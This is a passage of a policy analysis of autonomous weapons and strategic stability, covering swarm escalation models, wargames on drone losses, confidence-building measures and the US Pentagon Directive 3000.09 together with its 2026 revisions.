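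Speed also matters, because a fast glider that can get past defences to retaliate can also get past them to attack first. Klare warns that a country might use conventional hypersonic weapons early in a war to destroy radars and command centres, and that its rival might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear first strike. Poseidon is too slow to destroy an enemy's missiles before they can leave their silos, so the stabilising argument applies better to it than to Avangard. Burevestnik falls between them because its flight takes hours, but it could arrive with little warning, which would be useful in an attack on a government's leaders.

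In their introduction to the collection that includes Horowitz's essay, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) note that Russia has used hypersonic weapons in Ukraine without nuclear escalation so far, and that the weapons' effects have differed from prewar predictions. They also think rivals might yet use new technologies to restore a balance those technologies upset. The war provides little evidence about second-strike forces, since nobody has threatened those forces on a large scale with hypersonic weapons.

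### Would a power to redirect a weapon reassure the other side?

What the other side can predict depends on what the link to the weapon can do. If a ballistic missile has only a destruct system like the one Frankel proposed, the other side can expect it to hit either the forecast target or nothing, so the system doesn't give anyone else a reason to worry.

A link that can choose a new target has the opposite effect. If a cruise missile has fuel for another 1,000 km, its operator could send it to any point within an area of:

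π × 1,000² ≈ 3.1 million square km

The area the missile could still reach is about the size of India. Any country inside that area has to consider that it might become the target, even if the missile is currently heading elsewhere. The operator knows more than anyone else about where the missile will go, but the operator's plans may change, and other governments cannot see the change until the missile turns.

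A weapon is harder to predict when it can stay in flight for a long time. Watson's *Putins neuer Marschflugkörper* reports on an analysis by two MIT researchers, who say the Burevestnik missile could in theory stay in the air for many hours or even days. If it also had a working communications link, Russia could keep one flying off a rival's coast during a crisis and decide later whether to attack. Russia might describe this as a warning that it could withdraw at any time, but the rival would see a nuclear weapon minutes from its cities and would probably try to shoot it down.

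A recall can still reassure the other side if they can see it. Radar operators can watch a bomber or a cruise missile turn back, but, as Frankel warned, they can't see a warhead disarm itself. They also can't tell from a missile's path whether it has a command link. A government that claims it can recall its weapons therefore has the same difficulty proving it as one that claims to have automated their launch. Being able to redirect a missile also has a drawback for its owner, because a rival that believes this is possible may treat a stray missile as a deliberate attack.

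Advance notice could help with both conventional and nuclear missiles. Russia and the United States agreed in 2000 to set up a joint centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but six years later it had not opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and liability. Such a centre would be most useful for weapons with fixed paths. If Washington told Moscow that it had fired one ballistic missile at a particular target, Russian radar crews could check the destination within minutes, though they would have to take its word about the warhead. If it had fired a glider, they might also have to take its word about the target until the last few minutes. And if the missile could be redirected in flight, even an accurate notice might be out of date before it landed.

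## Could autonomous weapons escalate a crisis faster than people can stop them?

A government tracking a missile on radar may have only a few minutes to judge where it is going, but people still make that judgement. If two rivals both let their weapons fire without human approval, the weapons could start and continue an exchange of fire before anyone on either side understood what was happening. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that this would make crises more likely to become wars. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both want states to ban autonomous weapons.

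### Two swarms in a crisis

The argument starts with speed. A remotely piloted drone has to send pictures to its operator and wait for a command, so a drone that decides for itself can act sooner, which gives it an advantage in a fight. An army that would prefer to keep people in control may therefore feel it has to give up that control if its enemy does. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

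Suppose two such rivals are in a political crisis, and each has moved a swarm (a large group of drones that coordinate with each other) close to the other's. The software has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because a swarm that waits may lose most of its drones before it can use them. Some of those signs will be false. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's exhaust, as the Soviet satellite system did in 1983, or a rival drone might swerve because of a fault. If one swarm fires on a false sign, the other has a real attack to respond to.

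Neither side can test this encounter beforehand. Each can run its own software against a guess at the rival's, but the rival keeps its program secret and may change it at any time. A simple model shows how much can depend on that secret. Suppose that each swarm answers every shot one second later, Swarm A with *a* shots and Swarm B with *b*. Once both have replied, the number of shots has grown by a factor of:

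a × b

If both numbers are 1.5, the factor is 2.25, and one mistaken shot leads to a volley of nearly 1,500 after 18 seconds. If A's number is 0.5 and B's is 1.5, the factor is 0.75 and the exchange dies out. If A's designers choose 1.2 and test it against an assumed opponent that uses 0.8, the factor is 0.96 and the exchange dies out in every test. But if the real opponent uses 0.9, the factor is 1.08 and the exchange keeps growing. Real swarms would run out of ammunition and follow far more complicated rules, whose combined effect would be even harder to forecast.

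Altmann and Sauer also think that swarms would tempt governments to attack deliberately. An attacker would risk few soldiers, the drones could be cheap, and defenders would struggle against many drones arriving from several directions. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix drones, which are small enough for fighter jets to release in flight. A drone of this size could carry at most a few hundred grams, but that might be enough to kill a political leader or damage an antenna that a nuclear force depends on. Even if no government expected such attacks to disarm a nuclear rival, the possibility of an attack could make the rival more nervous.

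The pressure to fire first already exists at sea. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired submarine commander Tom Shugart, points out that in missile warfare a smaller navy can make itself the larger one with a surprise salvo. Imagine a navy of eight ships facing one of 12, where each ship's missiles can sink three-quarters of an enemy ship on average. If the smaller navy fires first, it sinks:

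8 × 0.75 = 6 ships

That leaves six ships facing eight. If the larger navy fires first, it can sink all eight. Both commanders have a strong reason to shoot early, and weapons that decide faster would leave them less time to find out whether they need to shoot.

Altmann and Sauer say this kind of escalation would occur only between rivals that both have autonomous weapons. Shugart writes that few major wars have begun with an accidental clash between ships or aircraft. He thinks the risk between the United States and China is higher than that history suggests, partly because both sides would gain so much by striking first and partly because they lack the reliable military communication links that Washington and Moscow had.

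### What the 2010 stock market crash can and can't show

Trading programs already interact in ways their designers did not intend. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million after two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other for weeks. If one program always charged 27% more than the other, and the other then matched it, a price starting at $100 would pass $23.7 million after 52 rounds, even though both programs were working as written. One of the sellers eventually noticed, before anyone had bought the book.

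On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. Altmann and Sauer write that programs that trade in fractions of a second played an essential part in the crash, and that circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too far or too fast, stopped it from spreading. On the Chicago exchange where much of the selling took place, a five-second pause gave buyers time to return.

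A stock exchange can halt trading because it runs the market. It sees every order, can stop every program at once, and has rules that all traders accepted before they joined. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades afterwards. Two navies have no common authority that could halt both, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. If one navy paused alone, the other could use the pause to attack.

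The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect, because an order to sell shares arrives almost instantly, while weapons have to travel. A missile flying at 1 km a second takes 20 seconds to cover 20 km, and a drone flying at 50 metres a second takes almost seven minutes. Seven minutes may be long enough for someone to call a commander, but it is hardly long enough for two governments to talk. The crash is therefore a better guide to swarms a few hundred metres apart than to fleets on opposite sides of a strait.

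### An accident or an order?

If people do stop an exchange, they still have to decide what it meant. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) examines what a government should conclude when a rival's autonomous weapon fires on its forces. The rival's leaders may have ordered the attack as a signal, or it may have been a software error. Governments face the same doubt about human soldiers, who sometimes act without orders, but a government can't question a rival's software or see its program from outside.

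The same event will look different in peacetime and in a crisis. Suppose that in a quiet month the chance of a deliberate attack is 0.1% and the chance of an accidental one is 1%. If an attack happens, the chance that it was deliberate is:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

In a crisis, the chance of a deliberate attack might rise to 5%, and the chance of an accident to 2% because more weapons are close together. Now the answer is:

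5 ÷ (5 + 2) ≈ 71%

If a rival's autonomous weapon attacks by accident, the rival can apologise and say it was unintended, but a government that had attacked on purpose might say the same thing. As these accidents became more common, the excuse would become more believable.

Pakistan did not retaliate when an Indian missile crossed the border in 2022, but there was no crisis at the time. In September 2025, around 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine, and NATO fighters shot some of them down. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course, and President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, insisted that it wasn't. NATO strengthened its air defences in the east but did not retaliate. The drones had killed nobody, which made it easier to leave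 open whether the incursion was deliberate.

A navy could try to prove its innocence by handing over its weapon's records, but this would reveal how the software recognises targets, and its rival might still suspect that someone had edited the files. Altmann and Sauer suggest that states could install "glass boxes", which would securely record all the data passing between a weapon and its operators. A state under suspicion would give the encrypted records to an international organisation. This might work for an investigation lasting months, but it would be too slow for a president deciding whether to retaliate that evening.

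Some incidents would occur when a weapon worked as intended but no one had ordered the action. CNAS gives the example of troops whose leaders tell them "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." A ship's captain can understand this and decide, for instance, to follow an intruder without firing. A drone can only follow rules that someone wrote earlier, perhaps without foreseeing the situation it meets. It might cross a border or fire a warning shot as its programmers intended, when its government would have wanted it to do nothing.

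If an autonomous weapon has no working communications link, its owner can't call it back when leaders agree to stop fighting. CNAS compares this with the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, which British and American troops fought because they had not yet heard that negotiators in Europe had signed a peace treaty.

### Would governments give weapons this much freedom?

Governments have reasons not to deploy weapons whose combined behaviour they can't foresee, though the argument so far assumes they will. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz points out that militaries want weapons that work as intended, which rules out weapons that start unwanted wars. They also want full control of their most destructive weapons, and national leaders want to keep their freedom to choose in a crisis. Armed forces test new equipment strictly, and in the United States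 the difficulty of testing AI has already slowed its adoption. Horowitz adds that tired, angry or badly trained people also make fatal mistakes, some of which software might prevent. Software that recognised a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think.

This argument is convincing for nuclear launches, which leaders reserve for themselves, but less convincing for hundreds of drones when officers and engineers write the rules of fire. The US Army wanted Patriot to work and to stay under its control, but still used the automatic mode in 2003 because missiles arrive so quickly. Testing also answers only part of Altmann and Sauer's objection, since an army can test its own weapon thoroughly without learning how an enemy's weapon will respond. CNAS warns that rivals may shorten their tests for fear that the other side will deploy first, a pressure that is strongest just before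 and during a war.

Horowitz expects the danger to change as people gain experience. When a technology is new, users may trust it more than it deserves. After some failures, they may trust it too little even though it has improved. Union generals did this in the American Civil War when they preferred muzzle-loading guns to better breech-loading and repeating rifles. Eventually, users' trust should match the technology's performance. He thinks the risk to stability is greatest in the early period, when armies are enthusiastic enough to deploy software that still has serious flaws.

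He thinks states that are sure of their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with AI. Such states gain little from automation and have much to lose from an accident, while vulnerable states have more reason to gamble on software that reacts faster or on nuclear weapons without crews. He mentions North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted. Dictators may also be tempted because software will not refuse an order or join a coup.

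American behaviour fits this pattern. The United States can rely on its submarines, and its commanders have been wary of automation. General Robin Rand, who led the command responsible for the Air Force's nuclear weapons, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions. When asked whether the country should build a system to retaliate automatically, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's AI centre, answered, "No. We do not." Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker than America's, is developing the uncrewed Poseidon. But Russia has many nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, so its choice might have more to do with American missile defences or prestige.

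AI might also weaken states' confidence that their missiles and submarines would survive an attack, a confidence that is supposed to keep them cautious. Drones and software that combines data from many sensors could help an attacker find missiles on trucks, and seabed sensors could help it track submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will make a disarming strike practical soon. If a truck drives at 40 km/h and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere within 20 km of where it was last seen, an area of about 1,260 square km. The attacker would have to follow every truck continuously and correct the aim of its missiles in flight. At sea, it would need huge numbers of sensors with better batteries than today's. But a government that believed its rival was close to solving these problems might start taking risks with automation before the rival had succeeded.

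Horowitz's thesis also barely addresses conventional weapons. A state that trusts its nuclear-armed submarines to deter attack might become more willing to send armed drones into disputed waters, just as nuclear stability can make smaller wars look safer to start. Its confidence would reduce the risk of a clash turning nuclear, but not the risk of a clash.

### Does losing a machine provoke less than losing a crew?

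If autonomous weapons replace people, an incident may kill nobody, and leaders may find it easier to let it pass. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites both incidents, along with Iran's destruction of a $130 million American drone in 2019. The United States responded with a cyber attack instead of bombs, and President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

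Real incidents differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, so Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, which played American officers planning a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. In four games the aircraft was a Predator drone, and in the other three it was a crewed plane and all four people aboard died. The scenario was otherwise the same, and each team had 30 minutes.

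| | Teams that lost a drone | Teams that lost a crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Planned to send forces to the wreck | 1 of 4, and only "if easy" | 2 of 3 |
| Typical mood | Joked about sending Katunia a bill | "The gloves are off" |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, those three could have been any of 35 combinations. The chance that they would be exactly the teams that had lost a crew is:

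1 ÷ 35 ≈ 3%

That is good evidence for such a small study. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, patrols to show strength or fighter escorts for the next drone, because they feared that doing nothing would invite more attacks. Lin-Greenberg then asked 158 American officers to choose a response to a similar attack, from no action up to an airstrike. On average they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even if the enemy had captured the pilot or the Americans had rescued him.

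All the players were American, none had to weigh public opinion as an elected leader would, and Katunia could not strike back during the game. The drone was also remotely piloted and had attacked nobody. In the encounter Altmann and Sauer fear, an autonomous weapon might sink a crewed ship, and the country that lost its sailors would be in the same position as the three teams that recommended strikes.

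The restraint also came from people who had half an hour to discuss what to do. Two swarms responding to each other within a second would lack that restraint unless their designers had programmed them to tolerate losses. Proponents of autonomous weapons sometimes say that machines could do this because they have no instinct to protect themselves.

Restraint after each incident could also lead to more incidents. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders might be readier to shoot down a drone if they expected no retaliation. *The Remote Revolution*, the Pardee School's account of a talk he gave at Boston University, adds that a drone's owner may start more confrontations because no pilots are at risk. He expects conflicts to be more frequent but generally less intense. If drones cut the chance that a confrontation becomes a war from 10% to 2%, they make war less likely overall only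 if there are fewer than five times as many confrontations.

### Games with faster machines

Lin-Greenberg's wargames tested the loss of a machine, while a wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, tested what happens when machines make decisions. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory report on conventional crises by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the RAND game. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their weapons' level of autonomy to signal resolve, much as a government might put its bombers on alert.

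This use of autonomy is worrying because sending the political signal also raises the chance of an accident. If a government gives its drones more freedom to fire in order to look determined, its rival may not notice the change until a drone shoots. Wong and colleagues thought that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signs that the other side wanted to de-escalate. They also suggested that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, which fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that the death of a crew provokes a stronger response.

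One wargame can show that fast machines might cause unwanted escalation, but not how often they would. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a series of crisis games from early 2023 that randomly varied players' uncertainty about how far a rival great power had built AI into its forces. The level of AI made no observable difference to the players' strategies, which generally combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. This is evidence against the idea that leaders will panic because a rival has AI. It is weaker evidence about weapons that fire within seconds, because people chose the strategy in these games.

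### An incidents agreement for autonomous weapons

Rivals have reduced the risk of accidental clashes before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a confidence-building measure that restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, set out signals for ships, and required the two navies to consult regularly. Collisions became fewer and less serious, but Soviet warships were still deliberately bumping American ones in the 1980s.

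CNAS and Horowitz have both proposed a similar agreement for autonomous weapons. States would tell each other when they deployed such weapons in disputed areas, agree on how the weapons should behave, and set up a hotline for incidents. Other states could check compliance by watching whether a drone kept its distance or crossed a line, without inspecting its software. A promise not to use autonomy would be much harder to check, since a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical.

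Existing rules don't fully cover uncrewed craft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then collided with it, and the drone crashed. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* says that dumping the fuel and flying in front of the drone would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. Rules for preventing collisions at sea also require ships to keep a lookout, which an uncrewed boat can't do in the usual sense. Updating these rules would be a modest step, but it would give both sides a shared description of dangerous behaviour. It might not have saved the Reaper, because the Russian pilot was interfering with it on purpose.

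CNAS has also considered several narrower measures.

| Measure | How it could help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mark autonomous weapons with paint, lights or a radio signal | A ship's crew would know that software might respond to them | A state could use false markings, and many weapons can switch modes |
| Keep them out of certain areas | Rival weapons would meet less often | The riskiest areas are those that both sides claim |
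| Signal when a weapon is out of control | The other side could avoid it and would be less likely to suspect an attack | An attacker could send the same signal |

China may not agree to safety rules for drones. In 2024 CNAS and the Hoover Institution at Stanford University ran an exercise about a crisis in the South China Sea around 2030, reported in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. The United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines, and both it and China deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused or cheated. Shugart, who organised the exercise, argued that they would give up little, because they would probably program their drones that way anyway.

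The swarm model supports them up to a point. In the model, an exchange dies out if the average number of shots one side fires in reply to each incoming shot, multiplied by the same average for the other side, is less than one. If China's drones fired 1.5 shots in reply to each American shot, the exchange would end as long as American drones fired fewer than 0.67 in reply to each Chinese shot. But an enemy who learned about this restraint could attack American drones and expect a weak reply.

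These confidence-building measures may help least in a crisis, when leaders need them most. CNAS (2024) reported that, according to scenario exercises, they might not work in a full-blown crisis, although uncrewed systems could then have stabilising effects of their own. Horowitz likewise thinks an incidents agreement would work best in peacetime. It could still reduce the number of collisions that start crises, and might give officers on both sides a number to call and some experience of using it.

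### Pauses built into the weapons

States could also try to build a similar circuit breaker into the weapons. CNAS suggests a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous weapons fire only after someone has fired at them. If both sides adopted it and their sensors never made mistakes, no exchange of fire between the weapons could start. A state could also adopt it alone and announce that its drones would only return fire.

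The posture depends on how the software decides that someone has fired. Suppose that 200 drones patrol for a 30-day crisis, and that each mistakes something harmless for an incoming shot once in 100,000 hours. Together they fly 144,000 hours, and the chance of at least one such mistake is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^144,000 ≈ 76%

A stricter rule would make the drones wait until the enemy had destroyed one of them. This would be an unreasonable demand on a crewed ship, but losing a cheap drone is acceptable if it avoids a mistaken war. The software would still have to distinguish an enemy hit from a crash caused by a malfunction. The rule would also be risky if the enemy's first attack could destroy most of the swarm at once, which is the situation Altmann and Sauer worry about. Spreading the drones out would reduce that risk.

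Designers could also cap the number of shots a swarm may fire before a person has to approve more. In the model where each side answers with 1.5 shots, a cap of 20 would end the exchange after about eight seconds and 40 shots. If only one side had the cap, the exchange would still end soon after that side stopped firing, as long as the other side's weapons were only returning fire. But if the enemy had begun a real attack, the capped swarm would have to wait for permission while the attack continued, and jamming could block that permission. A navy could set a high cap for defending a carrier and a low one for a patrol in disputed waters.

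Altmann and Sauer considered a more ambitious agreement in which the major powers would limit or forbid encounters between their swarms and promise not to use autonomous weapons against certain targets, such as nuclear forces. They doubted that any state with these weapons would accept such a large loss of military power. A ban on attacking nuclear forces seems easier to accept than a ban on swarm combat, because armies could still use the weapons elsewhere. But states could not verify it in advance, and a drone that strayed near a missile base would look like a violation.

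## How do armed forces decide how much autonomy a weapon may have?

Rival governments have agreed on very little about how their autonomous weapons should behave when they meet, so each writes its own rules. The United States has published some of the most detailed. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. A few months earlier, its Defense Science Board had urged it to use autonomy more aggressively, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. The January 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 to 24 pages and added a flowchart, a set of ethical principles and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

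### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive's three classes (semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous) largely determine how much approval a weapon needs. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand, for instance by wire. A drone that a pilot steers into its target over a fibre-optic cable therefore seems to fall outside it. The drone becomes semi-autonomous if software takes over for the last few hundred metres and homes in on the vehicle that the pilot marked, and autonomous if the software may also choose a different vehicle after losing the first.

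A fire-and-forget missile receives no guidance from its crew after launch. Many of these missiles switch on a radar or heat sensor near the end of the flight and home in on what it detects. The Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the sensor will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. A missile's class therefore depends partly on how its crew uses it.

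Suppose a crew fires an anti-ship missile at a warship 100 km away. At 250 metres a second the missile arrives after 400 seconds, and by then a warship sailing at 15 metres a second could be anywhere within 6 km of its old position. If there is on average one other vessel per 1,000 square km, the chance that at least one is inside that circle is:

1 − e^(−π × 6² ÷ 1,000) ≈ 11%

A missile three times as fast would shrink the radius to 2 km and the chance to about 1%. The directive doesn't set a figure that a crew must achieve. It also doesn't require any way of stopping the missile, so the case for treating it as semi-autonomous depends entirely on predictability.

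### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate a weapon. The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the American government explained that no single level suits every weapon and situation, and that judgment differs from control. An operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado came close to doing this.

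Pentagon spokesmen often describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the armed forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive never uses that phrase, and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human input. Such a weapon can satisfy the directive if people exercise enough judgment before activating it.

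### Clauses on predictability and clauses on control

Most of the directive's technical requirements concern predictability.

| Subject | Requirement | Main property |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The weapon must work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour | Predictability |
| Time and area | The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended | Predictability |
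| Later changes | Testers must check that new software has not weakened critical safety features | Predictability |
| Inability to keep to the limits | The weapon must end the attack or get further input from an operator | Both |
| Operator's controls | Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions | Controllability |
| AI | People must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour | Controllability |
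| Security | Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and hacking | Controllability, by its owner alone |

A weapon without a data link can comply with the directive's clause on time and area by using a timer and a geographic boundary. The clause on deactivating functions can't mean that operators must always be able to stop a weapon in flight, because the directive also allows fire-and-forget missiles.

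The clause on AI goes further and, taken literally, would rule out an AI-guided drone that nobody can contact, unless the drone can detect its own faults and break off its attack. But the Pentagon could argue that grounding the remaining drones after one misbehaves satisfies the clause. That would limit the damage from a flaw shared by 1,000 drones, though it would not protect people from the drones already in the air.

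The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select new targets by themselves when communications failed. The 2023 version omits this rule and lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against. The change may matter little in practice, because a drone that starts choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and would normally need senior approval. Once officials have approved such a drone, however, the directive does not forbid it from choosing targets after losing its link.

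### Review by senior officials

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, for example, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have examined the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures requires a new review. Whether a monthly software update requires one depends on what officials consider substantial.

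Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment. Operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed ships and vehicles from sudden or mass attacks are also exempt, as long as they select objects rather than people. The 2023 revision extended this exemption to weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. An uncrewed patrol boat in disputed waters could therefore fire automatically at a rival's approaching drones with an operator supervising but without the senior review. This resembles the encounter that Altmann and Sauer feared, although the supervisor might be able to halt it.

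The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, describes a provision that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, explaining why it was granted and how long it is expected to last.

A review before fielding must also confirm that someone will monitor the weapon in service. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The division that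 helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey is not direct evidence of how reviews under Directive 3000.09 work, but it suggests that the Pentagon has few people to carry out the monitoring the directive requires.

### The rules in December 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) had listed the January 2023 revision as the latest, and no newer version seems to have become public by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide to the rules in force. The Pentagon may have finished a revision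 without publishing it, but a law from December 2023 requires it to tell Congress about changes to the directive.

In April the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, reported the contents in June. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to systems in which AI starts actions and a human monitors them. It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, which is about the future.

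According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the June memorandum is meant to ensure that fielded AI systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". The administration is also buying autonomous weapons on a much larger scale. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in late 2025 with $225 million, was the subject of a $54 billion budget request for 2027:

54,000 ÷ 225 = 240 times as much

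These figures come from CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Hegseth, the defence secretary, has since proposed a command for autonomous warfare, which is due to start work by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If the number of weapons grows at a similar rate, a handful of senior officials will have many more to review, which would give them a reason to grant waivers or accept doubtful claims that a weapon is semi-autonomous.

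*Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that chooses targets and assigns drones to them. For example, a program might combine reports from many sensors, pick a building and send a missile to its coordinates. The missile does not select the target, and someone could argue that the program is not a weapon, yet together they select and attack a target without an operator. The wider definition would cover this case, but a definition that covered all software whose output can lead to a strike might also include ordinary maps and databases.

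A missile with a perfectly predictable path will still hit the wrong target if its target database contains errors. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly marked as a military site.

### Deveraux's four rules for using autonomous weapons

Mistakes like this support Deveraux's view that people make the most important decisions before launch. In a monograph he wrote for the Army War College in January 2026, before Trump ordered the new revision, he argues that Directive 3000.09 sets out how officials should develop and approve autonomous weapons but gives commanders little guidance on when, where and how to use them. He proposes adding rules in four areas.

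Certification would make one army organisation, such as its artillery centre, responsible for training, and soldiers would earn a formal qualification in planning attacks with autonomous weapons. Rules on authority would determine who may launch the weapons. He thinks that a certified staff that has planned a lawful attack has already exercised appropriate judgment, and warns against reserving the decision for unnecessarily senior officers. Restrictions would come mostly from a checklist that planners complete for each mission, since sweeping bans would make the weapons less useful. Accountability would require investigations of unintended engagements and perhaps a database of mishaps, like the one the military keeps for aviation accidents.

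These proposals rest on his claim that a human is always in the loop, since whether the loop includes people depends on where the analyst says it begins. He cites three old missions as precedents: hunting important targets, intercepting missiles and denying ground with mines.

His criticism of the directive is partly right. The directive already requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained, and requires commanders to use each weapon in line with its approval. But it does not tell a brigade commander what conditions must be met before launching an autonomous weapon at a particular valley.

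The claim that people are always in control is too broad, because it doesn't distinguish a weapon that someone can stop from one that nobody can. By the same reasoning, whoever lays a drifting mine still controls it after the current has carried it into a shipping lane. Mines are also an awkward precedent because they keep killing after the war they were laid for, which is why most states have renounced anti-personnel mines.

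Retained control also supports some of what Deveraux wants. Investigators can learn from a mishap only if they know what the weapon did, and a drone that destroys itself out of contact leaves them little more than wreckage in enemy territory. A data link sends back the pictures and decisions that his database would need. It might also let an operator abort an attack and prevent harm for which a commander could otherwise only be punished afterward.

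His advice on authority makes most sense in a war that is already under way. In a crisis, trained staff may be able to judge whether an attack on a patrol boat is lawful, but not whether it would wreck negotiations they know nothing about. A senior officer might know, so if junior officers launch weapons that fly for hours, a communications link would at least let their superiors reverse the decision.

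Some members of Congress want firmer guarantees. A Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgment, require reports on incidents involving autonomous weapons, and turn some of the directive's testing rules into law. NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what appropriate judgment looks like either. Horowitz, who led the directive's last revision under the Biden administration, is not very worried about the new revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thinks Congress should require by law that humans make decisions about the use of force.

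### China's definition

An operator's ability to stop a weapon does not affect whether the United States classifies it as autonomous, but China's definition excludes any weapon that can be stopped. In a paper for the Geneva talks in April 2018, China listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, it cannot be terminated once started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

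China presented these as characteristics that such a weapon should have together. Hardly any weapon does.

| Weapon | Impossible to stop? | Indiscriminate? | Learns in use? | Covered by China's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCAAS, the unlinked American missile-launcher hunter | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drifting mine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode | No | No | No | No |
| Drone with a data link that learns in the field | No | No | Yes | No |

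The United States would class the LOCAAS, the Patriot and the learning drone as autonomous weapons, and leaves the mine out only because its directive excludes all mines. A designer could keep a weapon outside China's definition by adding an off switch or a few rules about targets, or by fixing its software after testing. Any weapon that still met the definition would already be illegal, because the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks. China said at the time that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Under its definition, such a ban would require China to give up almost nothing.

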